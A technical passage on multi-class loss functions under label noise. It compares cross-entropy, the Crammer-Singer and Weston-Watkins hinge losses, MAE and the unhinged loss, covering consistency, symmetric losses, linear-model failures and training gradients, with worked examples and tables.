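Equal scores for all classes give an expected loss of 1. If every class has less than half of the labels, any lead raises the expected loss above 1. If one class has a share q greater than half, giving it a lead of 1 over all the others lowers the expected loss to 2(1 − q), which is less than 1. Wang and Scott take this exact threshold from Liu (2007), *Fisher Consistency of Multicategory Support Vector Machines*. They credit Zhang (2004), *Statistical Analysis of Some Multi-Category Large Margin Classification Methods*, with the proof that Crammer-Singer is consistent when every input has a majority class.

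For swaps between two lookalike classes, the threshold makes no difference. If 40% of the Bs are labelled D, a clear B still has 60% of the labels, and minimising any of the three losses gives "B". In RVL-CDIP, roughly 12% of the true memos are labelled "letter", so a clear-cut memo keeps a comfortable majority, and on such pages this theory gives cross-entropy no advantage over either hinge loss. Cross-entropy has an advantage over Crammer-Singer only when the noise is both heavy and spread over several classes, or when the inputs are ambiguous to begin with.

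When a page's class is ambiguous, a much lower noise rate can leave no class with a majority of the labels. Suppose a type of page is a memo 60% of the time and a letter 40% of the time, in a collection with ten classes. Redrawing 20% of the labels at random (ρ = 0.18) lowers the share of "memo" to exactly half. Redrawing 30% (ρ = 0.27) leaves "memo" with 45% of the labels, "letter" with 31% and every other class with 3%. Cross-entropy then scores memo 0.37 above letter, while Crammer-Singer ties all ten classes. Weston-Watkins does little better, because its best scores tie memo and letter and put the other eight classes 1 lower.

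How common such inputs are depends on the task. Zhu and colleagues suggest that every input might have a majority class in simple tasks such as MNIST, but probably not in ImageNet. In *Conditional Random Fields and Support Vector Machines*, Shi, Reid and Caetano (2018) studied dividing sentences into phrases, a task with an enormous number of classes because each class is a complete labelling of a sentence. They estimated that, without any added noise, about 700 of 2,012 test sentences had no labelling with a probability above one half.

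The same researchers also tested the threshold on a single input. One label had a probability of 0.46, and the others, between two and nine of them, shared the remaining 0.54 equally. Training with cross-entropy gave an error of 0.54, the lowest possible, for any number of classes. With the Crammer-Singer loss, the error grew with the number of classes, as one would expect if the scores tie and small numerical differences decide the prediction. A random pick among the classes would be wrong 67% of the time with three classes and 90% with ten.

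Shi and colleagues proposed a weighted average of the two losses, with weight α on cross-entropy. Near a tie in the ten-class example at ρ = 0.6, cross-entropy falls at a rate of 0.3 as the true class's lead grows, while Crammer-Singer rises at 0.2. Minimizing the average therefore breaks the tie only if 0.3α > 0.2(1 − α), or α > 0.4. Their condition on α is more lenient and appears to be wrong as stated. For the probabilities in their single-input test, it holds even at α = 0, which is the pure hinge loss that failed the test.

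### The tie as abstention

Ramaswamy, Tewari and Agarwal (2015), in *Consistent Algorithms for Multiclass Classification with a Reject Option*, give the Crammer-Singer tie a more favourable interpretation. They consider a classifier that may decline to answer, with a loss of 1 for a mistake and 1/2 for declining. Predicting a class of probability q has an expected loss of 1 − q, so declining is better whenever no class has a probability above one half, which is exactly when the Crammer-Singer scores tie.

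The rule they analyse predicts the top class if its lead over the runner-up exceeds a cutoff τ, and abstains otherwise. At the exact minimum, the lead is 1 for an input with a majority class and 0 for an input without one, so any cutoff between 0 and 1 works. Real training only gets near the minimum. For that case Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that

excess cost of the decisions ≤ excess Crammer-Singer loss / [2·min(τ, 1 − τ)]

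where "excess" means the amount above the lowest possible value. The bound is tightest at τ = 1/2, although they recommend choosing the cutoff on held-out data. They describe the result as a graceful failure, since the classifier still answers correctly where there is a majority and abstains elsewhere.

That is only partly reassuring for a user with noisy labels. In the ten-class example at ρ = 0.6, the classifier would abstain on every input, even though each input's true class is certain and is six times as common among its labels as any other class. Abstaining is the right decision if the aim is to match the noisy labels, because 60% of them differ from the true class, but the user wants to predict the true class. Most classifiers also have no option to abstain, so they output the class with the highest score, even though its lead is tiny.

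### When one wrong label is more common than the others

Symmetric noise is the most favourable case for Weston-Watkins. Now take three classes and class-dependent noise, under which an input of class A gets the label A with probability 0.40, B with 0.35 and C with 0.25. Minimising cross-entropy ranks the classes correctly, with A ahead of B by ln(0.40/0.35) = 0.13 and B ahead of C by 0.34. No class has a majority, so the best Crammer-Singer scores are all equal. For Weston-Watkins, the costs of the obvious candidates are these:

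| Scores for A, B, C | Expected Weston-Watkins loss |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.80 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.75 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 1.95 |

With scores 1, 1, 0, a label of A or B gives a loss of 1, because each falls short of the required lead over the other by 1. A label of C gives a loss of 4, because C falls short of the required lead by 2 against both A and B. The expected loss is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.75. With scores 1, 0, 0, a label of A gives no loss and a label of B or C gives a loss of 3, so the expected loss is 0.60 × 3 = 1.80. The best scores therefore place C below A and B but leave A and B tied.

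Wang and Scott show that ties like this follow a general pattern. Minimising the Weston-Watkins loss amounts to sorting the classes into tiers, like a ranking that allows ties. There is always a best solution in which neighbouring tiers are exactly 1 apart, so one only needs to compare a finite number of arrangements (12 for three classes). For an arrangement with two tiers, the expected loss is

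(number of classes in the top tier − 1) + K × (probability that the label is outside the top tier)

Adding a class to the top tier raises the expected loss by 1 and lowers it by K times that class's probability. With two tiers, the expected loss is therefore lowest when the top tier contains every class with a probability above 1/K. In the three-class example the cutoff is 0.333, so B, at 0.35, joins A in the top tier. In the ten-class example the cutoff is 0.1 and every wrong label has a probability of only 0.067, so the true class stays alone in the top tier. The formula is longer for arrangements with more tiers, but Wang and Scott prove that a class with a majority always ends up alone in the top tier.

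They developed this theory to explain earlier simulations by Doğan and colleagues, which compared nine multi-class support vector machines. Only the Weston-Watkins version succeeded both without noise and with massive label noise, although theorists already knew that its loss was not consistent. The tiers explain how it could succeed despite this. Under symmetric noise, all wrong labels are equally likely, so each has a probability below 1/K as long as the true class keeps more than 1/K of the labels.

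This protection depends on the wrong labels being evenly spread. With ten classes and a noise rate of 0.6 again, one wrong class might take 12% of the labels and the other eight 6% each. The true class still has 40%, more than three times the share of any other class. Yet a top tier with only the true class has an expected loss of 10 × 0.60 = 6.0, and adding the 12% class lowers it to 1 + 10 × 0.48 = 5.8. The best Weston-Watkins scores therefore tie the true class with this wrong one. Cross-entropy would give the true class a lead of ln(0.40/0.12) = 1.20 over it.

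With three classes, the best Weston-Watkins scores rank the most probable class alone in first place if it has more than half of the labels, or if the runner-up has less than a third. If all possible sets of three label probabilities are weighted equally, Crammer-Singer singles out the most probable class in 75% of cases, Weston-Watkins in 83%, and cross-entropy in all of them. Real label distributions aren't spread evenly, so these percentages are only a rough guide to the size of the gap.

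### What makes a loss consistent

Zhang established general conditions for the consistency of multi-class losses and showed that minimising some of these losses also yields estimates of the class probabilities. Cross-entropy meets both standards, as the worked example showed. Tewari and Bartlett (2007), in *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods*, give a geometric test that shows why the two hinge losses fail. They also prove that getting every input right in this way is necessary and sufficient for consistency in the usual statistical sense, which requires a classifier's overall error to approach the lowest possible error as its expected loss approaches the minimum.

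The test represents each choice of scores by a list of losses, one for each possible label. For Weston-Watkins, scores of 1, 1, 0 give the list (1, 1, 4). If the same list minimizes expected loss for label distributions with different most probable classes, the scores do not determine which distribution produced them. The list (1, 1, 4) minimizes expected loss both when the probabilities are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 and when they are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. For Crammer-Singer with three classes, the list (1, 1, 1) is optimal whenever any two classes have a probability of one half each.

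Such a list is a corner in the set of all achievable lists. In the Weston-Watkins loss, the corner comes from the kink at the margin, where the hinge loss becomes zero. Squaring each shortfall removes the kink, and Tewari and Bartlett prove that the resulting loss is consistent. Squaring doesn't fix the Crammer-Singer loss, because taking only the strongest rival creates a corner even when the function applied to each difference is smooth. Cross-entropy avoids both problems because it has no kink and includes all the rivals.

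A hinge loss can nonetheless be consistent. Lee, Lin and Wahba proposed a version that penalises the scores of the wrong classes directly and requires all scores to add up to zero:

Lee-Lin-Wahba = Σ over k ≠ y of max(0, 1 + s(k))

When this loss is at its minimum, the most probable class has a score of K − 1 and all the others have −1, whether that class has 90% of the labels or only 11% with ten classes. Tewari and Bartlett confirm that the loss is consistent, but it has not replaced the inconsistent versions. Wang and Scott report that in simulations by Doğan and colleagues it failed with low-dimensional inputs, even without noise. Liu offers two other fixes for inconsistent hinge losses, bounding the scores or capping the loss.

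### From Crammer-Singer to cross-entropy by temperature

The temperature formula of Zhu and colleagues, introduced above, gives the Crammer-Singer loss at λ = 0 and cross-entropy with a margin at λ = 1. They prove that if the margin is the same for all classes, the best scores at any positive, finite temperature rank all the classes in order of probability. Consistency only requires the top class to be right, but the full ranking is useful when, for example, a system shows its five best guesses.

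Inconsistency therefore appears only at the very end of the scale, when λ is exactly zero. The change is less sudden than this makes it sound. In the ten-class example at ρ = 0.6, with a margin of 1, the best lead for the true class depends on the temperature as follows:

| Temperature λ | Best lead of the true class |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.01 | 0.028 |
| 0 | 0 |

At low temperatures, the lead is close to λ·ln 16, so it shrinks in proportion to the temperature. At λ = 1, the lead exceeds the 1.79 of ordinary cross-entropy because of the margin. A loss with λ = 0.01 is consistent, but its lead is only 0.028, which random differences between scores could easily hide in a real training run. Consistency is a yes-or-no property, so it doesn't measure how clearly the right class stands out.

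As λ goes to infinity, the formula becomes the average difference between the classes' scores and the labelled class's score, plus a constant, which is a symmetric loss. Without a limit on the scores it has no minimum, because widening the most probable class's lead always lowers the expected loss. Zhu and colleagues prove that minimizing it ranks all classes correctly once the scores are bounded. They interpret the temperature as a setting for how much to trust the labels, low when they are reliable and high when they are doubtful.

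### How far the assumptions hold

In a real training set, most inputs appear only once, so a single label makes up 100% of the labels for that input and is the majority even if it is wrong. A network that can fit every example separately will therefore lower any of the three losses by reproducing the wrong labels, and the differences between the losses at ρ = 0.6 vanish. Those differences matter only to the extent that the network treats similar inputs alike, so that the labels of many examples jointly determine the scores. The experiments in which Rolnick and colleagues repeated each image with many contradictory labels come closest to the theoretical setting. At their highest noise level, the right label's share was far below the majority that the Crammer-Singer loss requires but still above 1/K.

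Training also rarely reaches an exact minimum. For Crammer-Singer in the ten-class example, giving the true class a lead of 0.1 raises the expected loss only from 1 to 1.02. A network could therefore learn the right class early and still give it a small lead when training stops. The tie describes where training would eventually end up, so accuracy need not fall to chance as soon as the noise rate passes one half.

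The hardest assumption to drop is that the model is unrestricted. A linear classifier, for example, cannot set the scores for each input independently, so lowering the loss on some inputs may raise it on others. Shi and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the model, consistency is still necessary, so minimizing an inconsistent loss will fail to find the best available classifier for at least some data. But consistency is no longer sufficient. Minimizing a consistent loss such as cross-entropy can produce a worse classifier than the best one the model can represent. In *Bayes Consistency vs. H-Consistency*, Zhang and Agarwal (2020) note that later work has found this kind of theory to be of limited value once the model is restricted.

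## Why neither loss is safe when the model is restricted

With two classes and symmetric noise below one half, the logistic and hinge losses both lead to the right class if the model can give every input its own score. A linear classifier can't do that, because it scores every input as a weighted sum of its coordinates, using the same weights. Wrong labels on some inputs can therefore cause mistakes on others. In *Random Classification Noise Defeats All Convex Potential Boosters* (2010), Long and Servedio proved that this can make a linear classifier no better than a coin toss, however low the noise rate.

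### Three points that defeat the hinge loss

Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, restate the construction with three points in the plane. All three belong to the positive class, and their positions depend on a small number γ. The classifier has two weights (a, b), and its score for a point (x₁, x₂) is a·x₁ + b·x₂. For γ = 0.02, two choices of weights give these scores:

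| Point | Coordinates | Share of the data | Score with weights (50, 0) | Score with weights (1, 9.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | (1, 0) | 1/4 | 50 | 1 |
| Upper | (γ, 5γ) = (0.02, 0.10) | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Lower | (γ, −γ) = (0.02, −0.02) | 1/2 | 1 | −0.176 |

With clean labels, the weights (50, 0) have a hinge loss of zero, since every score reaches the margin of 1. The weights (1, 9.8) misclassify the lower point and have a loss of 0.59.

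When 10% of the labels at every point are flipped, the expected loss of (50, 0) rises to 1.43, while that of (1, 9.8) is only 0.67. Nearly all of the loss of (50, 0) comes from the far point. The lower point is so close to the origin that only large weights bring it to the margin, and these weights give the far point a score of 50, so each wrong label there adds a loss of 51. Smaller weights would lower this loss, but no linear classifier that gets the lower point right has an expected loss below 0.776. The minimum is at (1, 9.8), so the linear classifier with the lowest expected hinge loss is wrong on half of the data.

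To see how little noise this takes, start at (1, 9.8) and raise the first weight, adjusting the second to keep the upper point at a score of 1. For each unit of the first weight, the far point adds ρ/4 to the expected loss and the lower point takes off 0.6γ(1 − 2ρ). If the first amount is larger, the classifier stays where it is. For γ below 1/6 it therefore fails whenever

ρ > 12γ/(5 + 24γ)

The threshold is 4.4% at γ = 0.02 and 0.24% at γ = 0.001. For every noise rate above zero, some γ gives a threshold below that rate, although any particular set of points tolerates a little noise.

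Van Rooyen and colleagues also trained hinge classifiers on random samples of 800 examples. The mean error over 125 trials was 15% at ρ = 0.1 and 42% at ρ = 0.4, with large differences between trials. They give γ as 1/2 for this example, but the best hinge classifier would then classify all three points correctly at any noise rate below one half. Their proof uses γ below 1/6, so it is unclear which value they used in these trials.

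### Logistic loss fails too

The argument relies on only two properties of the loss: the loss on a mislabelled example keeps growing as its score moves further to the wrong side of its label, and improving the score of a correctly labelled example can reduce the total loss by at most that example's current loss. Logistic loss has both properties. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) explains the failure in these terms. If an example's score is m units on the wrong side of its label, its logistic loss is about m for large m. The exponential loss used by AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds a classifier from many weak ones, is exp(m), so logistic loss is much more robust than exponential loss.

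Long and Servedio's theorem covers any loss that depends only on t·s, is convex and differentiable, never increases, slopes downwards at zero and approaches zero for large t·s. For every such loss and every noise rate between zero and one half, there are three points that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, but the linear classifier that minimises the loss under noisy labels has an error of 50% on them. Logistic loss meets the definition. The hinge loss doesn't, because it has a kink, but the calculation above shows that it fails too.

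Logistic loss is actually the more fragile of the two on these points. Minimising each expected loss at γ = 0.02 gives the following scores for the lower point, which should be positive:

| Noise rate ρ | Lower point's score, hinge | Lower point's score, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.03 | 1.00 | −0.12 |
| 0.05 | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| 0.10 | −0.18 | −0.14 |

Logistic loss fails from about 2.3% noise and the hinge loss from 4.4%. At a score of zero, the labels of the lower point push its score up with a net force of 1 − 2ρ under the hinge loss, but only half that under logistic loss. Both losses push the large score of a far point down with a force of about ρ. The hinge loss therefore tolerates almost twice as much noise here. This one hand-made dataset rules out any guarantee that cross-entropy is at least as good as the hinge loss, but it doesn't show that the hinge loss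 is better for linear classifiers in general.

### How much the example depends on the linear model

The classifier above has no constant term. Van Rooyen and colleagues note that adding one makes the problem trivial, because all three points are positive and a large constant classifies them correctly. The failure returns if the data also include the mirror image of each point through the origin, labeled negative. The constants +c and −c then have the same expected loss, and because the loss is convex, a constant of zero is at least as good as either.

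Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, argue that most papers citing the theorem wrongly blame convex losses, or boosting (the family of algorithms that includes AdaBoost), and leave out that the model was linear. They first show that the failure also occurs with losses that treat the two classes differently. They then give a boosting algorithm that can train several kinds of model. With linear models, the algorithm can fail on Long and Servedio's data, but with decision trees or nearest-neighbour classifiers it learns the right rule from the same data, with the same losses, at every noise level.

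This fits the theory for unrestricted models. A tree can put each of the three points in a separate leaf, where 90% of the labels are positive, so the far point has no effect on the lower one. But Mansour and colleagues assume access to every possible input, so they don't address whether a richer model would memorise wrong labels in a finite sample. A deep network can also bend its boundary around such points, so the example is more relevant to linear classifiers, including those trained on the fixed features of a pretrained network.

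### Several labels per input

Long and Servedio's data are separable before the noise, but Cheng and Duchi (2026) show in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning* that ordinary ambiguity in the labels is enough to cause the same failure. In the problems they consider, some linear classifier always predicts the most probable class, so the learner can represent the best possible classifier. For any convex loss based on t·s, they construct such a problem in which the minimiser is nearly perpendicular to that classifier. They also state a multi-class version for a family of models whose standard example is multi-class logistic regression. In that version, the model gives the right label probabilities on all but a small fraction ε of the inputs, yet training on single labels is still inconsistent.

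The remedy they study is to collect several labels for each input and train on the majority vote, which removes most of the noise before training. As the number of labels per input grows, the minimiser converges to the best linear classifier. On the three points with γ = 0.02 and ρ = 0.1, a vote of three independent labels is wrong 2.8% of the time, which is low enough for the hinge loss to classify all the points correctly, but not for logistic loss. A vote of five is wrong 0.9% of the time, which is low enough for both.

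Voting also helps the Crammer-Singer loss with an unrestricted model. Under symmetric noise at ρ = 0.6 with ten classes, no label has a majority and the scores that minimize the loss are tied. But when each input has many labels, the most frequent one is almost always the true class, so training on it gives that class a majority. Cheng and Duchi prove that voting makes a broad family of losses consistent in the limit, including max-margin losses, of which the Crammer-Singer loss is a special case.

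These results require each input's labels to be independent draws in which the correct class is the most probable. If most annotators would call a certain kind of memo a letter, adding votes makes the wrong label more likely to win. On a fixed budget, buying five labels per example also means labelling only a fifth as many examples. For datasets with one label per input, Cheng and Duchi consider a vote among an input's nearest neighbours, which instead assumes that similar inputs have the same class.

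### Losses that symmetric noise only rescales

The other approach is to train with a symmetric loss, such as MAE. Write L(s, k) for the loss when the scores are s and the label is k, and C for the constant total over all K labels. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* shows in a few lines that symmetric noise doesn't change the minimiser of such a loss. For an example with the true class y, the expected loss is

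(1 − ρ)·L(s, y) + [ρ/(K − 1)] × [sum of L(s, k) over k ≠ y]

By symmetry, the sum in the last bracket is C − L(s, y). Substituting it gives

[1 − ρK/(K − 1)]·L(s, y) + ρC/(K − 1)

The second term is a constant. The factor in front of L(s, y) is the same for every example and is positive as long as ρ < (K − 1)/K. The expected loss with noise is therefore a positive multiple of the expected loss without noise, plus a constant, so the same classifier minimizes both. The proof never adjusts the scores of one input independently of the others, so it holds for linear models and any other restricted model.

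The number of mistakes is itself a symmetric loss, because any prediction is wrong under K − 1 of the K possible labels. This is why the formula derived earlier for observed error contains the same factor. In both cases, a smaller factor means a weaker signal in a finite sample.

Cross-entropy and both multi-class hinge losses lack this symmetry, as their totals for the earlier memo and for three equal scores show:

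| Loss | Sum for scores 2, 0.5, 0 | Sum for equal scores | Symmetric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.42 | 3.30 | no |
| Crammer-Singer | 5.5 | 3 | no |
| Weston-Watkins | 7.5 | 6 | no |
| MAE | 2 | 2 | yes |

For the three losses that fail, the sum grows without limit as the lead of the top class grows.

This growth is what causes the trouble in restricted models. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* shows that any loss splits into a symmetric part and a part that is the same for every label, and that the split is unique up to constants. The label-independent part is the average of the loss over all labels, M(s). Under symmetric noise, the expected loss of an example becomes

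[1 − ρK/(K − 1)]·[L(s, y) − M(s)] + M(s)

Noise shrinks the part of the loss that depends on the label and leaves the other part, M(s), unchanged. For cross-entropy, M(s) is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores minus the average score. It rises as the scores move apart, so it penalizes confident predictions, and noise increases its relative weight. An unrestricted model lowers its leads separately for each input, without changing any prediction, but a linear model has to lower the far point's score and the lower point's score together.

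### Noise that is not symmetric

With other kinds of noise, a symmetric loss has a guarantee only under further assumptions. When the noise rate varies with the input but all wrong labels stay equally likely, the minimiser is unchanged under two conditions. The rate must be below (K − 1)/K everywhere, and some classifier in the model must have an expected loss of exactly zero on clean data. If the lowest clean loss in the model is r > 0, the classifier trained on noisy labels has a clean loss of at most r/[1 − Kρ(max)/(K − 1)], where ρ(max) is the highest noise rate of any input. With ten classes and a maximum noise rate of 0.6, this bound is 3r.

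Class-dependent noise requires three conditions besides symmetry:

- some classifier in the model has zero expected loss on clean data;
- the loss for any single label lies between 0 and C/(K − 1);
- for every true class, the right label is more probable than any particular wrong one.

MAE satisfies the second condition. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* calls the first restrictive. Under MAE, it requires the classifier to give every example's true class a probability of 1, which softmax only approaches as the scores go to infinity. If the data includes an ambiguous page that is a memo 60% of the time, the condition can't be met even in that limit.

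With two classes, the difficulty appears as soon as the flip rates differ. Van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015) prove in *An Average Classification Algorithm* that no non-trivial loss, not even the count of mistakes, then keeps all classifiers in the same order for all noise rates. Averaging a symmetric loss within each labelled class, and then across the two classes, avoids this problem. They show that this balanced average differs from its clean value only by a positive factor and a constant.

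### The unhinged loss

MAE is not convex in the scores, so training can get stuck in a poor solution. For two classes, van Rooyen and colleagues proposed a convex alternative, the unhinged loss, 1 − t·s. Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply to it because it has no lower limit. A far point with a score of 50 has a loss of 51 when its label is wrong and −49 when its label is right, and right labels are more common.

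Without a limit on the weights, the unhinged loss has no minimum, because scaling up a good classifier always lowers it. With a limit, the weights that minimize the loss point in the direction of the average of t·x over the training examples, so the classifier in effect compares a new input with the average positive and the average negative example. Flipping labels at rate ρ multiplies that average by 1 − 2ρ without changing its direction. For the three points, the average is (0.265, 0.015) with clean labels and (0.212, 0.012) with 10% noise, and the resulting weights classify all three points correctly in both cases.

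No other convex loss is symmetric, apart from changes of scale and added constants. If the losses under the two labels add up to a constant, each equals that constant minus the other. When both are convex, each must therefore also be concave, and only a straight line is both. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* (2026) extends the result to many classes, where the unhinged loss is

−s(y) + [s(1) + … + s(K)]/K

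It is the only convex symmetric loss that treats all classes alike and never increases with the labelled class's score, up to scale and constants and excluding trivial cases. Removing the floors from the Weston-Watkins loss gives K times this loss plus a constant, and the symmetric part of cross-entropy is exactly this loss. Removing the floor from the Crammer-Singer loss does not make it symmetric, because the maximum over rivals remains.

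Some convex losses withstand symmetric noise with a linear model even though they aren't symmetric themselves. For the squared loss (1 − t·s)², van Rooyen and colleagues show that symmetric noise only rescales the best linear classifier. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to the squared loss because this loss rises again once t·s exceeds 1.

Strong regularisation, meaning a heavy penalty on the squared size of the weights, gives the ordinary losses the same protection. If all scores stay between −1 and 1, no example exceeds the margin, and the hinge loss is 1 − t·s for label t and score s. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that above a certain penalty, the hinge and unhinged classifiers coincide. Logistic loss is nearly a straight line around zero, so as the penalty grows, its classifier approaches the same direction. Long and Servedio showed that penalising the absolute values of the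 weights instead doesn't help.

### Robust does not mean accurate

Symmetry guarantees only that noise leaves the minimiser unchanged, and the minimiser may have been poor to begin with. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, give an example with three positive points again: (1, 0) and (γ, √(1 − γ²)), each with a quarter of the data, and (γ, −2γ) with half. The first two are at distance 1 from the origin, so they dominate the average. At γ = 0.05 the average is about (0.288, 0.200), and the score of the third point is

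0.05 × 0.288 − 0.10 × 0.200 = −0.006

The unhinged classifier misclassifies half of the data even when every label is correct. Weights of (20, 0) would classify all three points correctly with zero hinge loss, so an ordinary hinge classifier can fit the clean data. Increasing the margin on a correctly classified example lowers the unhinged loss as much as an equal increase on a misclassified one, so easy examples with large coordinates can outweigh difficult ones.

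On real data, which loss does better depends on the dataset and the noise rate. On the iris flower measurements, van Rooyen and colleagues found an error of 35% for the hinge loss and 13% for the unhinged loss at ρ = 0.4, with no errors for either on clean labels. On another dataset, the unhinged loss had an error of 19% on clean labels against 5% for the hinge loss, and it did not do better until ρ = 0.2 (19% against 21%). They used a very weak penalty on the weights, and they point out that a strongly regularised hinge classifier would match the unhinged one. Long and Servedio acknowledge that the unhinged loss often gives reasonable accuracy on natural data.

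### Cross-entropy against MAE

Cross-entropy's reputation for fragility comes largely from experiments with neural networks and symmetric losses. *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, an early and influential example, compared cross-entropy, MAE and squared error on two image and four text datasets, using small networks, as was usual in 2017, and averaging clean test accuracy over six runs. The last column of the table shows results for class-dependent noise in which the correct label was always the most probable.

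| Dataset and loss | No noise | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 | Class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| MNIST, MAE | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% | 97.1% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, MAE | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| RCV1 news texts, cross-entropy | 91.3% | 87.4% | 79.1% | 74.2% |
| RCV1 news texts, MAE | 87.3% | 86.9% | 86.4% | 85.9% |

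MAE was more robust to noise than cross-entropy on all six datasets. On clean labels, cross-entropy sometimes did better, by four points on RCV1. Squared error, which is bounded but not symmetric, fell between the two on MNIST but did no better than cross-entropy on some of the text datasets. Higher dropout, which randomly switches off more of a network's units during training, made cross-entropy less sensitive to noise.

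The symmetry theorem can't fully explain these results. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model, cross-entropy also predicts the right class at ρ = 0.6, so its collapse on MNIST must have another cause. Networks trained with cross-entropy eventually fit the wrong labels. A large enough network could do the same with MAE, since fitting every training label exactly also minimizes MAE on a finite sample. In practice, MAE's gradient is very small on an example whose label the network assigns very low probability, so the network is slow to fit wrong labels and also slow to learn difficult right ones.

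None of these networks was trained with a hinge loss. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions* likewise compares cross-entropy with MAE, the multi-class unhinged loss and other losses designed for robustness. When such papers call cross-entropy sensitive to label noise, they mean compared with losses of that kind. Both multi-class hinge losses also fail the symmetry condition and are also unbounded on a badly mislabelled example, so the evidence for MAE is no reason to replace cross-entropy with a hinge loss.

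## What wrong labels do during training

Training rarely reaches the exact minimum of a loss, so the path it takes matters as well as where the minimum is. During training, a label affects the classifier only through the gradient, a list of slopes that show how fast the loss changes as each score changes. A training step pushes each score in the direction that lowers the loss, with a force equal to the size of the slope.

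### The push from one mislabelled page

For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the logits is the softmax probabilities minus the label vector, which has a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other. A training step therefore pushes the labelled class's logit up in proportion to 1 − p(y) and the logit of every other class k down in proportion to p(k).

The hinge losses push in whole units. As long as the labelled class leads by less than 1, Crammer-Singer raises it with force 1 and lowers its strongest rival with force 1. Weston-Watkins lowers every rival that is within the margin, each with force 1, and raises the labelled class with a force equal to the number of those rivals. For the earlier memo, with scores of 2 for memo, 0.5 for letter and 0 for invoice, the pushes are these:

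| Loss and label | Memo | Letter | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, "memo" (right) | +0.264 | −0.164 | −0.100 |
| Either hinge loss, "memo" (right) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy, "letter" (wrong) | −0.736 | +0.836 | −0.100 |
| Crammer-Singer, "letter" (wrong) | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Weston-Watkins, "letter" (wrong) | −1 | +2 | −1 |

If the memo score were 20, cross-entropy would push the memo score down and the letter score up with a force of almost exactly 1 each, as Crammer-Singer does. So a page keeps its influence under all three losses even when the classifier scores another class far above the labelled one.

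In a neural network, these pushes pass from the scores to the parameters that produced them. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* points out that for cross-entropy, a wrong label changes only the label vector in that calculation. This reverses the push on two classes, the true class and the labeled class.

### Right and wrong labels together

Similar inputs share most of the parameters that determine their scores, so early in training the network responds roughly to the average force from their labels. With ten classes, symmetric noise at ρ = 0.6 again, and equal starting scores, every class has a softmax probability of 0.1. The average cross-entropy force on the true class is then 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 upwards. For Weston-Watkins, the forces worked out earlier give 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.0 upwards.

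For Crammer-Singer, the strongest rival is undefined when all scores are equal. If a random draw decides, the true class is the rival for one wrong label in nine, and the average force is 0.4 − 0.6/9 = 0.33 upwards. A slight lead for the true class changes this completely:

| Loss | Force on the true class, equal scores | Force on the true class, slight lead |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | +0.3 | +0.3 |
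| Weston-Watkins | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Crammer-Singer | +0.33 | −0.2 |

Once the true class has the highest score, each wrong label under the Crammer-Singer loss puts its full downward push on that class's score. Cross-entropy and Weston-Watkins spread the push over all nine classes other than the wrong label.

When all class scores are equal, the Weston-Watkins gradient points in the same direction as the cross-entropy gradient but is K times as large, or ten times with K = 10 classes. At that point, switching from cross-entropy to Weston-Watkins has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for both losses therefore compares different step sizes as well as different losses.

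The reversal under Crammer-Singer is less abrupt across a whole dataset, because scores vary from input to input. Suppose the true class is the strongest rival on a share π of the mislabelled examples. At ρ = 0.6, the average force on the true class is then 0.4 − 0.6π, which stays positive until π reaches two thirds. In this rough picture, the network learns the true class on about two thirds of the inputs before progress stalls. At ρ = 0.8 it would stall at one quarter, and below ρ = 0.5 it would never stall, which matches the one-half threshold derived earlier.

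### Cross-entropy is almost linear at equal scores

Cross-entropy has a further advantage early in training. Around equal scores it is approximately

log K − [s(y) − average score] + ½ × (variance of the scores)

The part in square brackets, with its minus sign, is the multi-class unhinged loss, the linear symmetric loss of the previous section. The variance term is the first one that breaks the symmetry, and it is tiny when the scores are close together. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* credits Shoham and colleagues with the linear approximation and calls cross-entropy "locally symmetric" there. With ten classes, a correct label and equal scores for the nine rivals, the approximation works as follows:

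| Lead of the true class | Cross-entropy | Linear part only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.213 | 2.213 |
| 1 | 1.461 | 1.403 |
| 4 | 0.153 | −1.297 |

Symmetric noise only rescales a symmetric loss, and it also only rescales the cross-entropy force when all classes have equal scores. With ten classes at equal scores, the force on the true class is 0.9 without noise and 0.3 at ρ = 0.6, exactly one third for every input. As the classifier grows more confident in the true class, the ratio shrinks. When the true class has a probability of 0.3, the force is 0.7 without noise but 0.1 with it, and at a probability of 0.4 the noisy force is zero.

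The Weston-Watkins loss is exactly symmetric while all scores lie within 1 of each other, because none of its terms is clipped to zero and the loss equals K times the unhinged loss plus a constant. The Crammer-Singer loss has no linear approximation at equal scores, because taking the maximum over rival classes creates a corner there.

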